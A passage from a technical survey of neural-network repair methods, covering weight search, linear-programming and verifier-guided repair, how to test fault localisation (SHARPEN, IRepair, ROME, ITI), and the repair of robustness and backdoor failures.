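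*Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* repairs several errors at once. Companies in the car industry supplied risk levels for different misclassifications. The method localises each error and searches for a patch separately, then merges the patches according to risk. Using these risk levels sets priorities more sensibly than using a single α for every failure.

Search is the right choice for an urgent, narrow error when the engineer can change the model's weights but lacks the time or data to retrain it. Sohn and colleagues present Arachne as a quick fix that complements retraining.

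### Following the gradient for selected weights only

Gradient descent can also update a few weights while the others stay fixed. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022), in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, do this with I-REPAIR, which needs the misclassified inputs and some correct ones but not the training set. It estimates from gradients which weights affect the failures more than the correct inputs, and updates those weights by the usual training rule. I-REPAIR reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 90% compared with other repair methods, so where another method loses 10 points of accuracy, I-REPAIR could lose as little as 1.

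In the two-neuron example, gradient descent can satisfy both images by increasing d₂ alone, by any amount between 0.5 and 0.6, but not by changing d₁ alone. The gradient on the 4 is twice as large for d₁ as for d₂, so a method that used only the failing image would choose d₁. Dividing each weight's influence on the 4 by its influence on the 9 gives 2/3 for d₁ and 1 for d₂, which favours d₂.

The evidence for using gradient descent to repair selected weights is mixed. Sohn and colleagues tried ordinary gradient training on the weights that Arachne had selected, and it barely changed the networks' behaviour. They suspect that gradient descent gets stuck where the loss is uneven, while differential evolution can get past those places. Henriksen and colleagues' results suggest that localised gradient training can work, so the different outcomes may depend on how many weights each method is allowed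 to change and by how much.

The approach suits large networks because backpropagation computes the gradients for all the selected weights in one pass, whereas an evolutionary search becomes slow with thousands of unknowns. *IRepair* (2025), a separate method despite its name, applies selective training to large language models. It chooses which parts of the model to train by adapting program slicing, a debugging technique that isolates the statements affecting a given result. The usual alternative is to train all the parameters on cleaner text, which can reduce toxic output but makes the model less versatile.

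### Freezing neurons

An even simpler repair is to disable the suspicious neurons. IDNN, which You and colleagues list among the neuron-level methods, searches for the smallest set of neurons that can be frozen to remove the unwanted behaviour, so it does not have to find any new weights.

A neuron frozen to fix one failure can no longer help the network classify other images. If the engineer sets the first neuron in the example to 0, both images have activations (0, 1) and a margin of 0.2. The network then classifies the 4 correctly, but it also classifies the 9 as a 4. Any other fixed value would also give both images the same label, because only the first neuron's activation differed between them.

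Freezing therefore suits failures that depend on neurons with little other use. Backdoors may fit this description, because the neurons that detect the attacker's trigger may do nothing for ordinary images. Freezing is a poor choice when the model confuses two classes that look alike.

### Solving for the smallest change

All the methods so far try something and test the result. For the last layer, an engineer can instead write down the requirements as inequalities and solve them. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to d₁ and d₂. The smallest repair is the solution to this problem:

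minimise |δ₁| + |δ₂|

subject to 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.5 and 3δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 0.6

The first inequality raises the 4's margin from −0.4 to at least 0.1, and the second keeps the 9's margin at or below −0.1. Subtracting one from the other gives δ₁ ≤ 0.1. Each unit of δ₁ reduces the δ₂ needed by two units, so the best δ₁ is the largest one allowed. The solution is (+0.1, +0.3), which changes d to (−0.2, 0.5). The 4's margin is now −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the 9's is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1.

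This is a linear program because, once a standard trick has removed the absolute values, the goal and the inequalities involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by constants. Solvers can handle very large linear programs, and repairing LeNet5 takes only a small one. Its last layer has 850 parameters, and each image needs nine inequalities, one for each wrong class, so repairing 105 failures takes 945 inequalities.

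A linear program can also show that no repair exists. Suppose the 9 had activations (4, 2), twice those of the 4. Its margin would always be twice the 4's, so the two margins could never have opposite signs. The solver would report that the inequalities conflict, and the engineer would know to try an earlier layer. Gradient descent would keep failing, and as Sotoudeh and Thakur note, the engineer could not tell whether different training settings would have worked.

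The guarantee covers only the inputs in the program. If the engineer leaves out the 9, the smallest repair adds 0.25 to d₁, which breaks the 9. A provably minimal change to the weights is therefore not necessarily a minimal change to the network's behaviour. The engineer should include passing inputs in the program, especially ones close to the failures.

### Provable repair of earlier layers

The same approach fails in earlier layers because ReLU neurons switch on and off. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) and so switches on at x = 1. If a repair doubles its weight, the neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1) and switches on at x = 0.5, so the repair changes both how strongly the neuron responds and which inputs it responds to. The formula for the output then changes as the weights change, and finding a repair for even a single layer becomes NP-hard, meaning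 no known method is fast in every case.

Their tool, PRDNN, separates the two effects by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The second has the repaired weights and computes the values, but it takes its on/off pattern from the first. With that pattern fixed, the output for a given input depends linearly on the weights of any one layer, so a linear program can find the smallest repair. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns together, so the problem would no longer be linear.

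The repaired network is no longer an ordinary network. It needs special software and up to twice the arithmetic, and its output can change abruptly. In the example, the repaired neuron still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is 2x − 1 = 1, so it jumps from 0 to 1. Two almost identical inputs can therefore get quite different outputs. APRNN, a later method that You and colleagues list, keeps the original architecture.

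PRDNN can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit classifiers had an accuracy of 96.5% on clean images but only 20% on foggy ones. A straight line through the space of images joins a clean digit to its foggy version, and every point on it is the same digit with a different amount of fog. Along this line, the network's output is linear between the points where a neuron switches on or off, so if the margin is 0.1 at one such point and 0.4 at the next, it lies between 0.1 and 0.4 everywhere in between. The repair therefore needs to satisfy the inequalities only at these points and the two ends of the line. The points stay fixed during the repair because the first copy of the network never changes.

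This works well for lines and less well for larger regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the pieces for lines in large networks and for two-dimensional regions in medium-sized ones. A region that lets all 784 pixels of a digit image vary has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶, even before the network's pieces divide it. Listing the corners is therefore infeasible for most robustness requirements on images.

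*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) presents REASSURE, a method that repairs ReLU networks without changing their original weights. These networks behave linearly within each of many small regions of the input space. For each failing input, REASSURE adds a small patch network that corrects the output in that input's region, and a support network that confines the correction to the region and its surroundings. REASSURE finds the patch by solving a linear program. The method is sound, meaning that its repairs remove the failures, and complete, meaning that it always finds a repair.

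The strict locality is useful if the engineer must not change any other behaviour. But it probably limits how far the repair generalises, because another closed 4 may lie in a different region that the patch doesn't affect. REASSURE suits a short list of inputs that the network must get right, but makes less sense for a failure that occurs in many forms, since each form may need its own patch.

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) combines fault localisation with constraint solving. It selects suspicious weights in the last layer or an intermediate one, then solves for small changes to them. Intermediate layers have no labels to specify what their neurons should output, so NNrepair infers these requirements. It produces a separate expert for each class. The repairs improved overall accuracy only slightly, with larger gains on poisoned and adversarial images.

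### Recent work on larger regions

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a technique that avoids listing corners. Although the paper is about fairness, the idea is general. Suppose a requirement must hold at every point p of a region that the inequalities Ap ≤ D describe, and that it concerns the lowest value of Cᵀp, where C depends on the repair. Choose a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, and call the list of multipliers λ. If Aᵀλ = −C, then

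Cᵀp ≥ −λᵀD for every p in the region

This bound comes from multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results. The best choice of λ makes the bound exact, a result known as linear programming duality, so the solver can look for the repair and the multipliers together. The region with 784 varying pixels has 1,568 sides, two per pixel, so the solver needs 1,568 multipliers instead of a check at each of 10²³⁶ corners. The inequalities must also describe or safely bound what the other layers do. If the bounds are loose, the program may reject repairs that would work.

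The general repair problem remains very hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k parameters can make a network satisfy a requirement on every input in a region. If the new values come from a finite grid, this problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. A proposed solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but checking a proposed repair means verifying the network on the whole region, which is itself hard. The paper only conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in the class.

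The same paper notes that repair tools usually search over continuous values and then round them. Rounding can undo a guarantee. In the two-neuron example, the linear program gave the 4 exactly its required margin of 0.1. If the hardware stored d₁ and d₂ in steps of one eighth, −0.2 would become −0.25, and the 4's margin would fall to 0. An engineer should set a larger margin than necessary and verify the network again after rounding.

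### Alternating a verifier and a repairer

Many safety requirements cover a whole region, for example that a collision-avoidance network must never turn an aircraft towards a nearby one. A verifier is a program that either proves such a requirement or returns a counterexample, an input that violates it. Counterexample-guided repair uses the verifier in a loop:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves the requirement, stop.
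2. Add the counterexample to a list.
3. Change the network so that it satisfies the requirement on every input in the list, and go back to step 1.

*Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Guidotti, 2021) describes two ways to carry out the third step. The simpler is to retrain the model on the original data plus the counterexamples. The other uses solvers for logical formulas or for linear programs with whole-number unknowns to find the smallest change to the weights that stops the failure.

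Each round deals with a finite list, but the requirement covers infinitely many inputs, so the loop might never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter, in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied when it does. They treat the whole task as one optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints:

minimise J(w) subject to s(x, w) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

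Here w is the list of weights, J is the quantity to keep low (such as the loss on ordinary data), and s is negative when the network violates the requirement. The third step solves the same problem with only the listed inputs as constraints.

If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, the loop terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, under mild conditions. For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop may run forever if the region is unbounded. It is still unknown whether the loop always terminates for neural networks with a bounded region, which is the case that matters most in practice.

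Most verifiers return the first counterexample they find, so the repair loop may never end, even for the simplest models. Suppose a model has one weight w, and the requirement is w − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, and the repairer always makes the smallest change that works. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the repairer sets w to 1 and the loop ends. A verifier that returns the first counterexample it finds might instead return 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on, and the repairer would raise w to each value in turn without ever reaching 1.

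However, Boetius and colleagues never saw the loop run forever in their experiments, and verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample usually sped up the repair. Some falsifiers, which look for counterexamples quickly but can't prove that none exist, also saved time. An engineer could use a falsifier for the early rounds, but the last round needs a verifier.

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) applies a verification-guided repair tool, NREPAIR, to 36 small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. NREPAIR divided the inputs into partitions and repaired 98.46% of those that needed it by modifying a small number of neurons. The network provably satisfies the requirement on the repaired partitions but has no such guarantee on the other 1.54%, which an aircraft may well encounter. Counterexample-guided repair is the right choice when the requirement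 covers a region of inputs and the network is small enough to verify. For a larger network, the engineer may have to settle for a guarantee on a finite list of inputs, or for test results alone.

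## Testing whether the localisation was right, and how far repair depends on it

Many repair methods, including Arachne and CARE, first choose which weights or neurons to change, and their designers generally assume that a better choice leads to a better repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, which introduces SHARPEN, concludes from its experiments that effective repair "strongly depends on accurate fault localization".

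Testing whether accurate localisation leads to successful repair requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the repair, and there is no agreed measure for trained networks. *DeepFD* (2022) describes the faulty neuron as an analogy with a faulty program statement, and adds that adjusting a neuron's weights after training does not help pinpoint flaws in the training program. Researchers therefore often judge the localisation by whether the repair worked. The abstract of *Arachne Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* describes the method as localising weights "on which it can generate effective patches". If accurate localisation means finding such weights, it leads to successful repair by definition, and no experiment could test whether it does.

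The two-neuron classifier shows why a successful repair is a poor test of localisation. Suppose it originally had d = (−0.08, 0.2). The margins were then 0.04 for the 4 and −0.04 for the 9, so it narrowly read both images correctly. Somebody then changed d₁ to −0.3, which made the network misread the 4, so the fault is in d₁ by construction. But an engineer who wrongly blames d₂ and raises it by 0.55 still repairs the network, with margins of 0.15 and −0.15 that are safer than the original ones.

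### The evidence from ordinary software

In ordinary software, localisation can be checked against an independent standard, the lines that a developer changed to fix the bug. Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018), in *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, used this standard to study 14 automated repair tools for Java and the 395 real bugs in Defects4J, a public collection. The tools' usual set-up combines Ochiai scores with an old version of GZoltar, a program that runs the tests and records which lines they execute. This set-up listed a faulty line among its suspects for 263 of the bugs, while a newer version of GZoltar did so for 321. The old version ranked a faulty line first for only 45 bugs and in the top ten for 140.

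These settings bias comparisons between repair tools, which researchers usually rank by the number of bugs fixed. SimFix used the newer version of GZoltar, which gave it a chance to fix 58 more bugs than the old version would have. HDRepair assumed the faulty method was known. Either tool might outrank a rival because it had better information about the fault's location, even if its patches were no better.

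Liu and colleagues also found that bugs that tools had fixed correctly tended to rank higher in the lists of suspects than bugs no tool had fixed. This supports the claim for ordinary software, although a simple bug may be easy both to find and to fix. The link isn't strict, because a few tools produced patches for bugs whose faulty lines the usual set-up did not list at all.

### Comparing suspicious neurons with random ones

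There is no developer's patch for a trained network to check the localisation against, but a control experiment can separate the effect of the localisation from that of the repair. The engineer runs the same repairer with the same budget on the same number of neurons, chosen from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or at random. If the repair works on the top-ranked neurons and fails on random ones, the ranking contains useful information. If it works equally well on both, the localisation contributed nothing, even if the repaired network is good.

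The control can be run without knowing the true fault, but it tests only whether the ranking helps this particular repairer. In the two-neuron example, a ranking that put d₂ first would pass.

For a fair comparison, the random neurons should come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, as well as being equal in number, because the number of weights per neuron can vary widely between layers. In a typical image network, a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer takes three colour channels as input and has 27 weights, while one in a late layer takes 512 channels and has 4,608. Twenty early filters give the repairer 540 weights to adjust, and twenty late ones give it 92,160.

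Comparing top-ranked neurons with bottom-ranked ones is an easier test to pass than comparing them with random ones. A neuron may score low because it does almost nothing, in which case changing it will not repair anything. If changing the top-ranked neurons repairs more than changing the bottom-ranked ones, this only shows that the ranking separates active neurons from idle ones.

### How SHARPEN chooses and repairs neurons

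SHARPEN scores neurons by their Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the team's result, over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the activations in a layer, and the result is the network's score for a chosen class. Suppose two neurons feed a pooling step that outputs 1 if either is active. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas CARE would give neither any credit.

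Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible for a large network, since the number of possible orders grows so fast. SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares the activations on an input with reference activations on benign images and passes the differences backwards through the network in a single pass. To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN takes these steps:

1. Give the same triggered image to the attacked network and to the clean network from before the attack, and compute the Shapley value of every activation in both.
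2. Score each layer by the average absolute difference between the two sets of values.
3. In the highest-scoring layers, score each neuron by its own difference, and keep the top k.
4. Trace each chosen neuron to its weights. In a convolutional filter, these are the weights whose products with their inputs are largest. For example, a weight of 0.73 on an input of 1.62 contributes about 1.18.

In one image network with a backdoor, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores.

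The comparison needs a clean network, which is a serious restriction. In the experiments, the researchers made each attacked network by training a clean one for ten more epochs on data that included backdoor images. Someone who still has the clean version can usually go back to it instead of repairing the attacked one, while someone who downloaded the attacked network from a stranger has nothing to compare it with. For adversarial attacks and unfairness, the paper describes a contrast between inputs that violate the requirement and benign ones, but in much less detail.

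SHARPEN then searches for new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. It draws a population of candidate changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, and shifts the distribution towards the best. The distribution's covariance matrix records which weights should change together. In the two-neuron example, the smallest repair raised d₁ by 0.1 and d₂ by 0.3, and a search that adjusted each weight separately could easily miss that combination. For a change δ to the chosen weights, the search minimises

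D(δ) = w₁ × defect(δ) / defect(0) + w₂ × accuracy loss + w₃ × distance(δ) / distance(0) + w₄ × ‖δ‖²

The defect is the attack's success rate or the unfairness. The distance compares activations on violating inputs with the original network's activations on benign ones. The last term discourages large changes.

### What SHARPEN repaired

The researchers tested SHARPEN on three image networks with three kinds of backdoor each. The backdoor attacks' success rate fell by an average of 98.7%, 99.97% and 91.9% in the three networks. These are relative changes, so in one network a fall of 99.12% took the rate from 97.25% to about 0.9%. Accuracy changed by an average of −1.0%, +4.7% and −5.3%. The success rate of adversarial attacks fell by 95.0% and 99.8% in two networks, with accuracy losses below 0.7%. The adversarial test images came from attacks on the original networks, so these figures do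 not measure how well the repaired networks would resist a new attack. Unfairness fell by an average of 78.05% over five tests on census and credit data.

SHARPEN also had a better average score than every rival in all three tasks. The score is the change in accuracy minus the change in the defect. SHARPEN took an average of 80 seconds to remove a backdoor, compared with almost four hours for CARE.

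SHARPEN's largest reported lead on backdoors, 10.56 points over a rival called INNER, is based on an impossible number. The paper reports that INNER raised a traffic-sign network's accuracy by 19.86%, but the network started at 86.89%, so its accuracy would have ended above 100%. If a minus sign was left out, INNER's score is too high and SHARPEN's lead over the next-best method is about 14.5 points.

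### What the random and bottom-ranked controls found

The paper reports all three versions of the control for one example of each defect. The table gives the relative fall in the attack's success rate or in unfairness.

| Defect | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Bottom-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, image network | 99.12% | 0.51% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial attack, image network | 95.00% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
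| Racial unfairness, census network | 90.80% | 36.36% | 16.67% |

For the backdoor and the adversarial attack, the repair worked only on the top-ranked neurons. For racial unfairness, repairing random neurons achieved 40% of the reduction achieved by repairing the top-ranked ones, so repair depended much less on localisation. One plausible reason is that a backdoor relies on a few neurons that do little else, while many features in census data are related to race and many neurons respond to them.

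The difference may also come from the size of the networks. A random draw of k of a network's N neurons will include k²/N of the top k on average. Twenty random neurons from a network of 3,000 will include about 0.13 of the top 20, but twenty from a network of 140 will include nearly three. The census network is small, with six layers, so its random set may have contained some of the neurons that SHARPEN blamed. Repairing unfairness in a large network, or a backdoor in a small one, would help separate the two explanations.

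The controls also have weaknesses. The paper gives one figure per cell, without showing how much results vary between random draws. That hardly matters for the backdoor, where the gap is very large, but another draw for racial unfairness might have scored well above or below 36%. The paper also doesn't state whether the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones. If they came from the whole network, the experiment may show mainly that SHARPEN picked the right layers. The search settings may also favour the top-ranked neurons, because the researchers examined their effect on SHARPEN's own repairs and did not tune them separately for random neurons.

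One of those settings is the number of neurons. On a single backdoor in a single network, the score was highest with 20 neurons and declined with more. It declined because the search became harder. A set of 40 neurons that includes those 20 allows every repair that the 20 allow, so the best possible repair cannot get worse. A different search might do best with a different number, so the result does not show that 20 neurons were at fault.

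The researchers also suggest that the bottom-ranked neurons matter more for normal performance than for the defect, since changing them can reduce accuracy without repairing much. Only the results from the census network support this, where accuracy fell by 3.05%. In the other two networks, changing the bottom-ranked neurons reduced accuracy by 0.14% and 0.06%, less than changing random ones did, which suggests that those neurons had little effect of any kind.

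Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) also removed parts of their fairness repair method, FairFLRep, one at a time, and found that it helps to consider fairness in localisation as well as in repair.

### Giving the same neurons to another repairer

If a localisation method has found the right neurons, more than one repair method should be able to use them. The SHARPEN paper tests this by replacing CMA-ES with RACOS, another gradient-free search method. On the same neurons, RACOS reduced unfairness by an average of 87.40%, compared with 78.05% for CMA-ES, but it also reduced accuracy more (3.02% against 1.84%). The paper concludes that the repairs succeeded largely because of the localisation.

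This is weak support, because they ran the test only on unfairness, the one defect that changing random neurons could also partly repair. The search method also mattered a good deal. CMA-ES reduced unfairness between men and women in the census data by 57.14% and RACOS reduced it by 97.22%, although both changed the same neurons.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, ran a more useful version of the experiment with INNER. INNER uses a model probe, a technique for reading what a network's internal activations represent, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. They found that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons INNER had selected. Because each method is compared with itself, the improvement cannot come from a better repair method, and it shows that INNER's neurons are better targets than the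 ones those methods choose for themselves. Some random neurons might be better targets too, if a method's own choice is poor enough.

### Choosing a block of a language model

The right unit for localisation is also uncertain. *What to Blame?* (Duran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is about the granularity of fault localisation in neural networks. In Liu and colleagues' study, the usual set-up found the right file for 344 of the 395 bugs, the right method for 268 and the right line for 263. A tool that reports larger units will therefore appear more accurate, but it also leaves the repairer with more to search.

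*IRepair* uses very large units. It reduces toxic output in language models by training one block of the network at a time, where a block is a layer of attention together with the feed-forward layer that follows it. Counting active neurons, as DeepFault does, would not work well for attention, which multiplies two sets of numbers together. Two strongly negative values, −3 and −5, give a product of 15 and so a large effect, even though a ReLU neuron with a negative input would be off. IRepair instead measures how sensitive the loss on toxic text is to each block's weights:

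sensitivity = √( Σ (∂L/∂w)² ), summed over all the weights w in the block

At every training step, IRepair computes this value on a few toxic examples, picks the block with the highest sensitivity, and trains only that block on non-toxic alternatives to them. The researchers tested it on three models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights. They gave each model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored its output from 0 to 100 with an automatic toxicity detector.

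Training the most sensitive block at each step reduced average toxicity from 43.6 to 8.0. When the researchers trained the least sensitive block at each step instead, toxicity was 41.1. It was hardly better, at 40.9, when they ranked the blocks once, before the repair, and trained only the top one throughout. The gap between 8.0 and 41.1 looks like strong support for localisation, but the 40.9 result weakens that support.

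The researchers explain this by suggesting that toxicity may involve several blocks, and that a different block may become the most sensitive once training has improved the first. That is reasonable, but IRepair may also do better simply because it changes more of the model, since it can train many blocks in turn while the fixed version can train only one. A useful control would be to train a random block at each step. If that reduced toxicity to about 8, training a variety of blocks would explain the improvement, and the sensitivity ranking would be unnecessary.

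A second set of runs suggests that the training settings matter as much as the location. These runs used a higher learning rate and an extra loss term that keeps the model's ordinary text close to the original. In the largest model, training only the top block reduced toxicity from 48.2 to 4.3, slightly better than choosing the block afresh at each step (4.7). Training the same block with the earlier settings had left toxicity at 37.4. The researchers attribute the success to the concentration of toxicity in this model, where the top block was 28% more sensitive than the next, compared with 8% and 6.5% in the other two models. But that concentration was the same in both sets of runs, so it cannot explain why only the second succeeded. An engineer who had seen only the failure might have wrongly concluded that the localisation was bad.

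### Editing facts away from where they are stored

Research on facts in language models provides the strongest evidence against the claim. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured where a model stores a fact, changed the fact at different layers, and checked whether the changes worked best where it was stored.

They located facts by causal tracing. A model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy text again, but copy the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carried information about the fact:

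tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If the restored probability is 0.47, for instance, the effect is about 0.51. Like CARE's attribution, it measures the result of an intervention.

To change facts, they used ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix in a single layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it already answered correctly.

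At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

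ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing, because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their other experiments, which added ordinary fine-tuning, a third editing method and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. That largest gain came on an artificial task they had designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the noisy text.

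They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may correctly identify where the model carries the information, but that does not establish where to intervene.

How far this carries over to other repairs is uncertain. Hase and colleagues studied short factual sentences in two models and warn against generalising to other kinds of knowledge or other methods. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J also has about 67 million weights, so almost any layer may have room for one new fact. SHARPEN's 20 neurons leave much less freedom, so the choice of location could matter more. Tracing also helped show which word's activations to edit, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that word.

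### Random locations under a better repair

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) followed up this work with the random control, and its result affects how to read all the experiments above. It studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, small units that work in parallel within each layer. An earlier method, ITI, trains a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads where the classifier does best and shifts their activations towards those of true answers.

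Wang and Veitch first compared these 16 heads with 16 random sets of the same size, using ITI's own shift. The selected heads performed clearly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect, which indicates that the localisation was right.

They then replaced ITI's simple shift with a trained edit, using an optimisation algorithm to find the change to each set of heads that most raised the probability of true answers over false ones. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model, but so did editing the same random sets that had failed before. The selected heads had looked special because ITI's shift was a poor edit that happened to work better on them. ITI calculates the shift from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, so the shift is probably mostly noise where the classifier does badly.

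Sixteen heads might be too many to test the localisation. Wang and Veitch therefore tried 24 random heads one at a time, and each of five was enough on its own. ITI's classifier would not have ranked any of the five highly. Location still made some difference, since the other 19 heads did less well. But if about a fifth of all heads are each enough, a random set of 16 will contain at least one of them about 98% of the time (1 − (19/24)¹⁶), which would explain why the random sets succeeded.

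SHARPEN's ablation resembles the first of these two experiments. It shows that CMA-ES can remove a backdoor through the top-ranked neurons but not through random ones. A stronger repairer might succeed with either set. In that case, the ranking would not be evidence that the top-ranked neurons are the fault, though it would still be valuable to an engineer who has only CMA-ES and a limited budget.

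On this evidence, a good ranking helps a repairer that can make only small changes or search for only a short time, and it helps more with some defects than with others. But the accuracy of localisation does not always limit how well repair works. GPT-4 repaired training programs about as well without being told which settings were faulty, and retraining, which changes every weight, can do better than methods that pick a few neurons.

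### How to report localisation accuracy

A paper or safety report that claims to have located a fault should separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the repair. The following procedure does so at moderate cost:

1. State what the localisation needs (failing inputs, a clean model, the training data) and what it selects. Give the number of neurons or blocks and also the number of weights that the repairer may change.
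2. Choose the repairer, its budget and its settings on validation data. Either tune them separately for each way of choosing neurons or use settings that were not tuned for any of them.
3. Repair the top-ranked neurons, at least 19 random sets and the bottom-ranked neurons. Draw the random sets from the same layers, with about the same number of weights.
4. Report the repair rate and the regressions for every set, on inputs that played no part in the repair. Give the range for the random sets as well as their average.
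5. Calculate how often a random choice does as well as the ranking: p = (1 + number of random sets that match or beat the top-ranked set) / (1 + number of random sets). If the top-ranked neurons beat all 19 random sets, p is 1/20, or 5%.
6. Repeat the comparison with a stronger repairer and with several values of k. If the advantage disappears, report that the ranking saves effort, and do not claim that it found the cause.
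7. Where possible, plant a fault by altering known weights in a sound network, and report how high the method ranks them. Some benchmarks for memorised text work in this way, by training a small, known set of weights to store a passage.

Only the planted fault measures accuracy as Liu and colleagues use the term for ordinary software, though a method may do worse on faults that arise naturally in training. Repairing the random sets is feasible for small and medium networks. SHARPEN's search takes about 24 seconds on the smallest of its three backdoored networks and 169 seconds on the largest, so 19 random repairs would take roughly 8 and 53 minutes respectively.

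## Repairing robustness, backdoor and fairness failures

Ordinary testing on labelled data reveals errors such as a misread digit, but it usually misses robustness, backdoor and fairness failures. Engineers have to produce these failures with an attack, a trigger or a comparison between people, and the repaired network may then behave well only on inputs produced in the same way.

### Robustness: repairing one attack

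For robustness, the failing set consists of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack alters them slightly. A common attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss, keeping the change to each pixel within the allowed limit. A localiser compares the activations on altered images with those on the originals. An image counts as repaired if the new network classifies its altered version correctly. This test is too easy because the attack used the old network's weights, while a real attacker would attack the new network.

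The two-neuron classifier shows what can go wrong. After the smallest repair, its weights were (−0.2, 0.5), the 4 had activations (2, 1) and a margin of 0.1, and the 9 had activations (3, 1) and a margin of −0.1. Suppose an attacker can shift each activation by up to 0.2. The worst shift lowers the 4's margin by

0.2 × (|−0.2| + |0.5|) = 0.14

The altered 4 has activations (2.2, 0.8) and a margin of −0.04, so the network classifies it as a 9. The engineer requires a margin of at least 0.1 on the altered 4 and at most −0.1 on the 9. The smallest repair that meets both requirements changes the weights to (−0.9, 2.6), and the stored attack no longer works. But the weights now add up to 3.5 in absolute value instead of 0.7. This makes the 9 five times easier to attack, because changing its class now takes an activation shift of only 0.03 instead of 0.14.

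The engineer should therefore attack the repaired network again, with more steps, several random starting points and more than one method. At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning that it is designed to defeat the repair using knowledge of how it works. Some repairs only hide the gradient. For example, if a repair rounds every activation to the nearest whole number, very small changes to the pixels usually don't affect the output. The gradient is then 0, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though a slightly larger change may still alter the predicted class. An adaptive attack can use a smooth approximation of the rounding, or search without gradients.

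An attack that can change the input by any amount should succeed almost every time, and an attack that uses the network's weights should do at least as well as one that does not use them. If either condition fails, the attack is probably too weak to show that the network is robust.

Adversarial training is the standard alternative to repairing a few neurons. It trains the whole network to solve

minimise over w: average of [ max loss(w, x′, y) over all x′ within the limit around x ]

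Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current network at every step. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images often falls, and the protection may not extend to other changes, such as rotation. Repairing a few neurons makes sense if the engineer lacks the training data or computing time, but a fair comparison would test the repaired network and the adversarially trained one with the same fresh attacks.

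No pair of weights protects both images in the two-neuron example from a shift of 0.2, so no training method could. The margin needs a constant term. A margin of 2.5 − a₁ gives the 4 a score of 0.5 and the 9 a score of −0.5, and a shift of 0.2 leaves both on the correct side of zero. Some failures therefore require changing the network's structure.

### ArchRepair: changing the structure of a block

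*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repairs the structure and weights of one block of layers together. Here "robustness" means accuracy under 15 natural corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. These corruptions are not chosen to defeat the network, so the results do not show whether the repaired network would resist an attack.

To repair a network for one corruption, they collect 1,000 corrupted images that it misclassifies, add them to the original training data, and test on the remaining images. The method has four steps:

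1. Give every neuron a Tarantula score s, as DeepFault does.
2. Calculate each neuron's average gradient g on the failing images, and multiply s by |g − G| / max |g − G|, where G is the average over all blocks.
3. Take the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 50, and select the block that contains most of them.
4. Search for a better structure for that block, starting from its existing structure and weights.

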